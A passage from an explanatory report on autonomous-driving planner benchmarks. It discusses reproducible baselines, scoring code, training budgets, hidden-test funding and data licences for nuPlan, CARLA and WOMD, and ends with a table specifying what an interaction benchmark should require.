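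Published baselines also need working code. Urban Driver, an early learned planner, scored 68 in IDM traffic on nuPlan's official leaderboard but only 50 on Val14. Val14 was probably not much harder, because a version of the winning planner scored almost the same on both. Dauner and colleagues suggest the gap arose because the organisers had used different training data and settings. Scoring code is just as important. The sample results in CARLA's documentation show a penalty factor of 0.8 for one red light, but the printed formula gives 0.71.

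Driving benchmarks mostly let researchers set their own training rules. Marvi and colleagues set a good example by reporting their seeds, training budget and hardware, though they used fewer seeds than the ten in Gorsane and colleagues' protocol. A benchmark could have one category with a fixed training budget, to compare learning methods, and an open category for the best driver. Without the fixed-budget category, a new method might win only because its inventors had more computing power.

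A hidden test also needs continued funding, because it is useful only while someone keeps it running. CARLA can offer free evaluation because sponsors and collaborators support it. nuPlan's leaderboard closed before Dauner and colleagues could submit their final planner, which left researchers with public scenes such as Val14. Before launching a hidden test, the organisers should secure several years of funding and say what will happen when the money runs out.

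Licences limit what a benchmark can distribute. WOMD is free for non-commercial research, but Waymo states in its *FAQ* that the licence should not be considered open source. Waymo's March 2025 terms allow researchers to share the data only with other registered users. Researchers may publish trained networks under the same restrictions, but nobody may use those networks to operate a vehicle. A company can therefore publish a WOMD benchmark result but can't put the winning policy in a car, even on a test track. Waymo's instructions for Waymax state that the software has a separate licence, also for non-commercial use. nuPlan's recordings were also released for non-commercial use. CARLA is the easiest to build on, because its code is open source and its towns are artificial.

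### A specification

The table lists what a benchmark for driving interaction should require and how far existing ones already go.

| Item | Requirement | Already met? |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | A driver that ignores interaction fails; another driver is known to succeed | Partly: BehaviorBench's interactive scenes defeat PDM, but PDM also lacks lane changes |
| Traffic | Several kinds of driver, with a separate score for each | Yes: BehaviorBench |
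| Main score | Share of drives that reach the goal without causing a collision or leaving the road | Partly: BehaviorBench gives zero to all other drives but mixes comfort and lane position into the score |
| Other measures | Comfort, speed and rule violations reported separately | Partly: Bench2Drive reports efficiency and comfort |
| Effects on others | Added delays, collisions and failed trips, compared with a reference driver | Yes: VehicleArena, for language-model drivers |
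| Number of scenes | At least 5,800 independent scenes to tell 0.8% from 0.4%, or more if scenes share drives | Partly: some PufferDrive papers use 10,000 WOMD scenes but do not adjust for shared drives |
| Version | Scenes, traffic, physics and scoring frozen under one number | Partly: CARLA numbers its leaderboard versions |
| Hidden test | Organisers run each planner on secret scenes with some secret traffic agents | Partly: CARLA runs the planners, but no driving benchmark covered above keeps its traffic agents secret |
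| Training | Ten seeds, a stated budget and a fixed-budget category | No: individual papers state seeds and budgets, but the benchmarks do not require them |
| Reference code | Working baselines, trained weights and scoring program, with known results | Partly: BehaviorBench and nuPlan have public code and baselines |
| Licence | Anyone may copy the scenes and run the test | Yes for CARLA; WOMD restricts copying and commercial use |
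| Upkeep | A named maintainer, several years of funding and a plan for closure | Partly: CARLA has a maintainer and sponsors |
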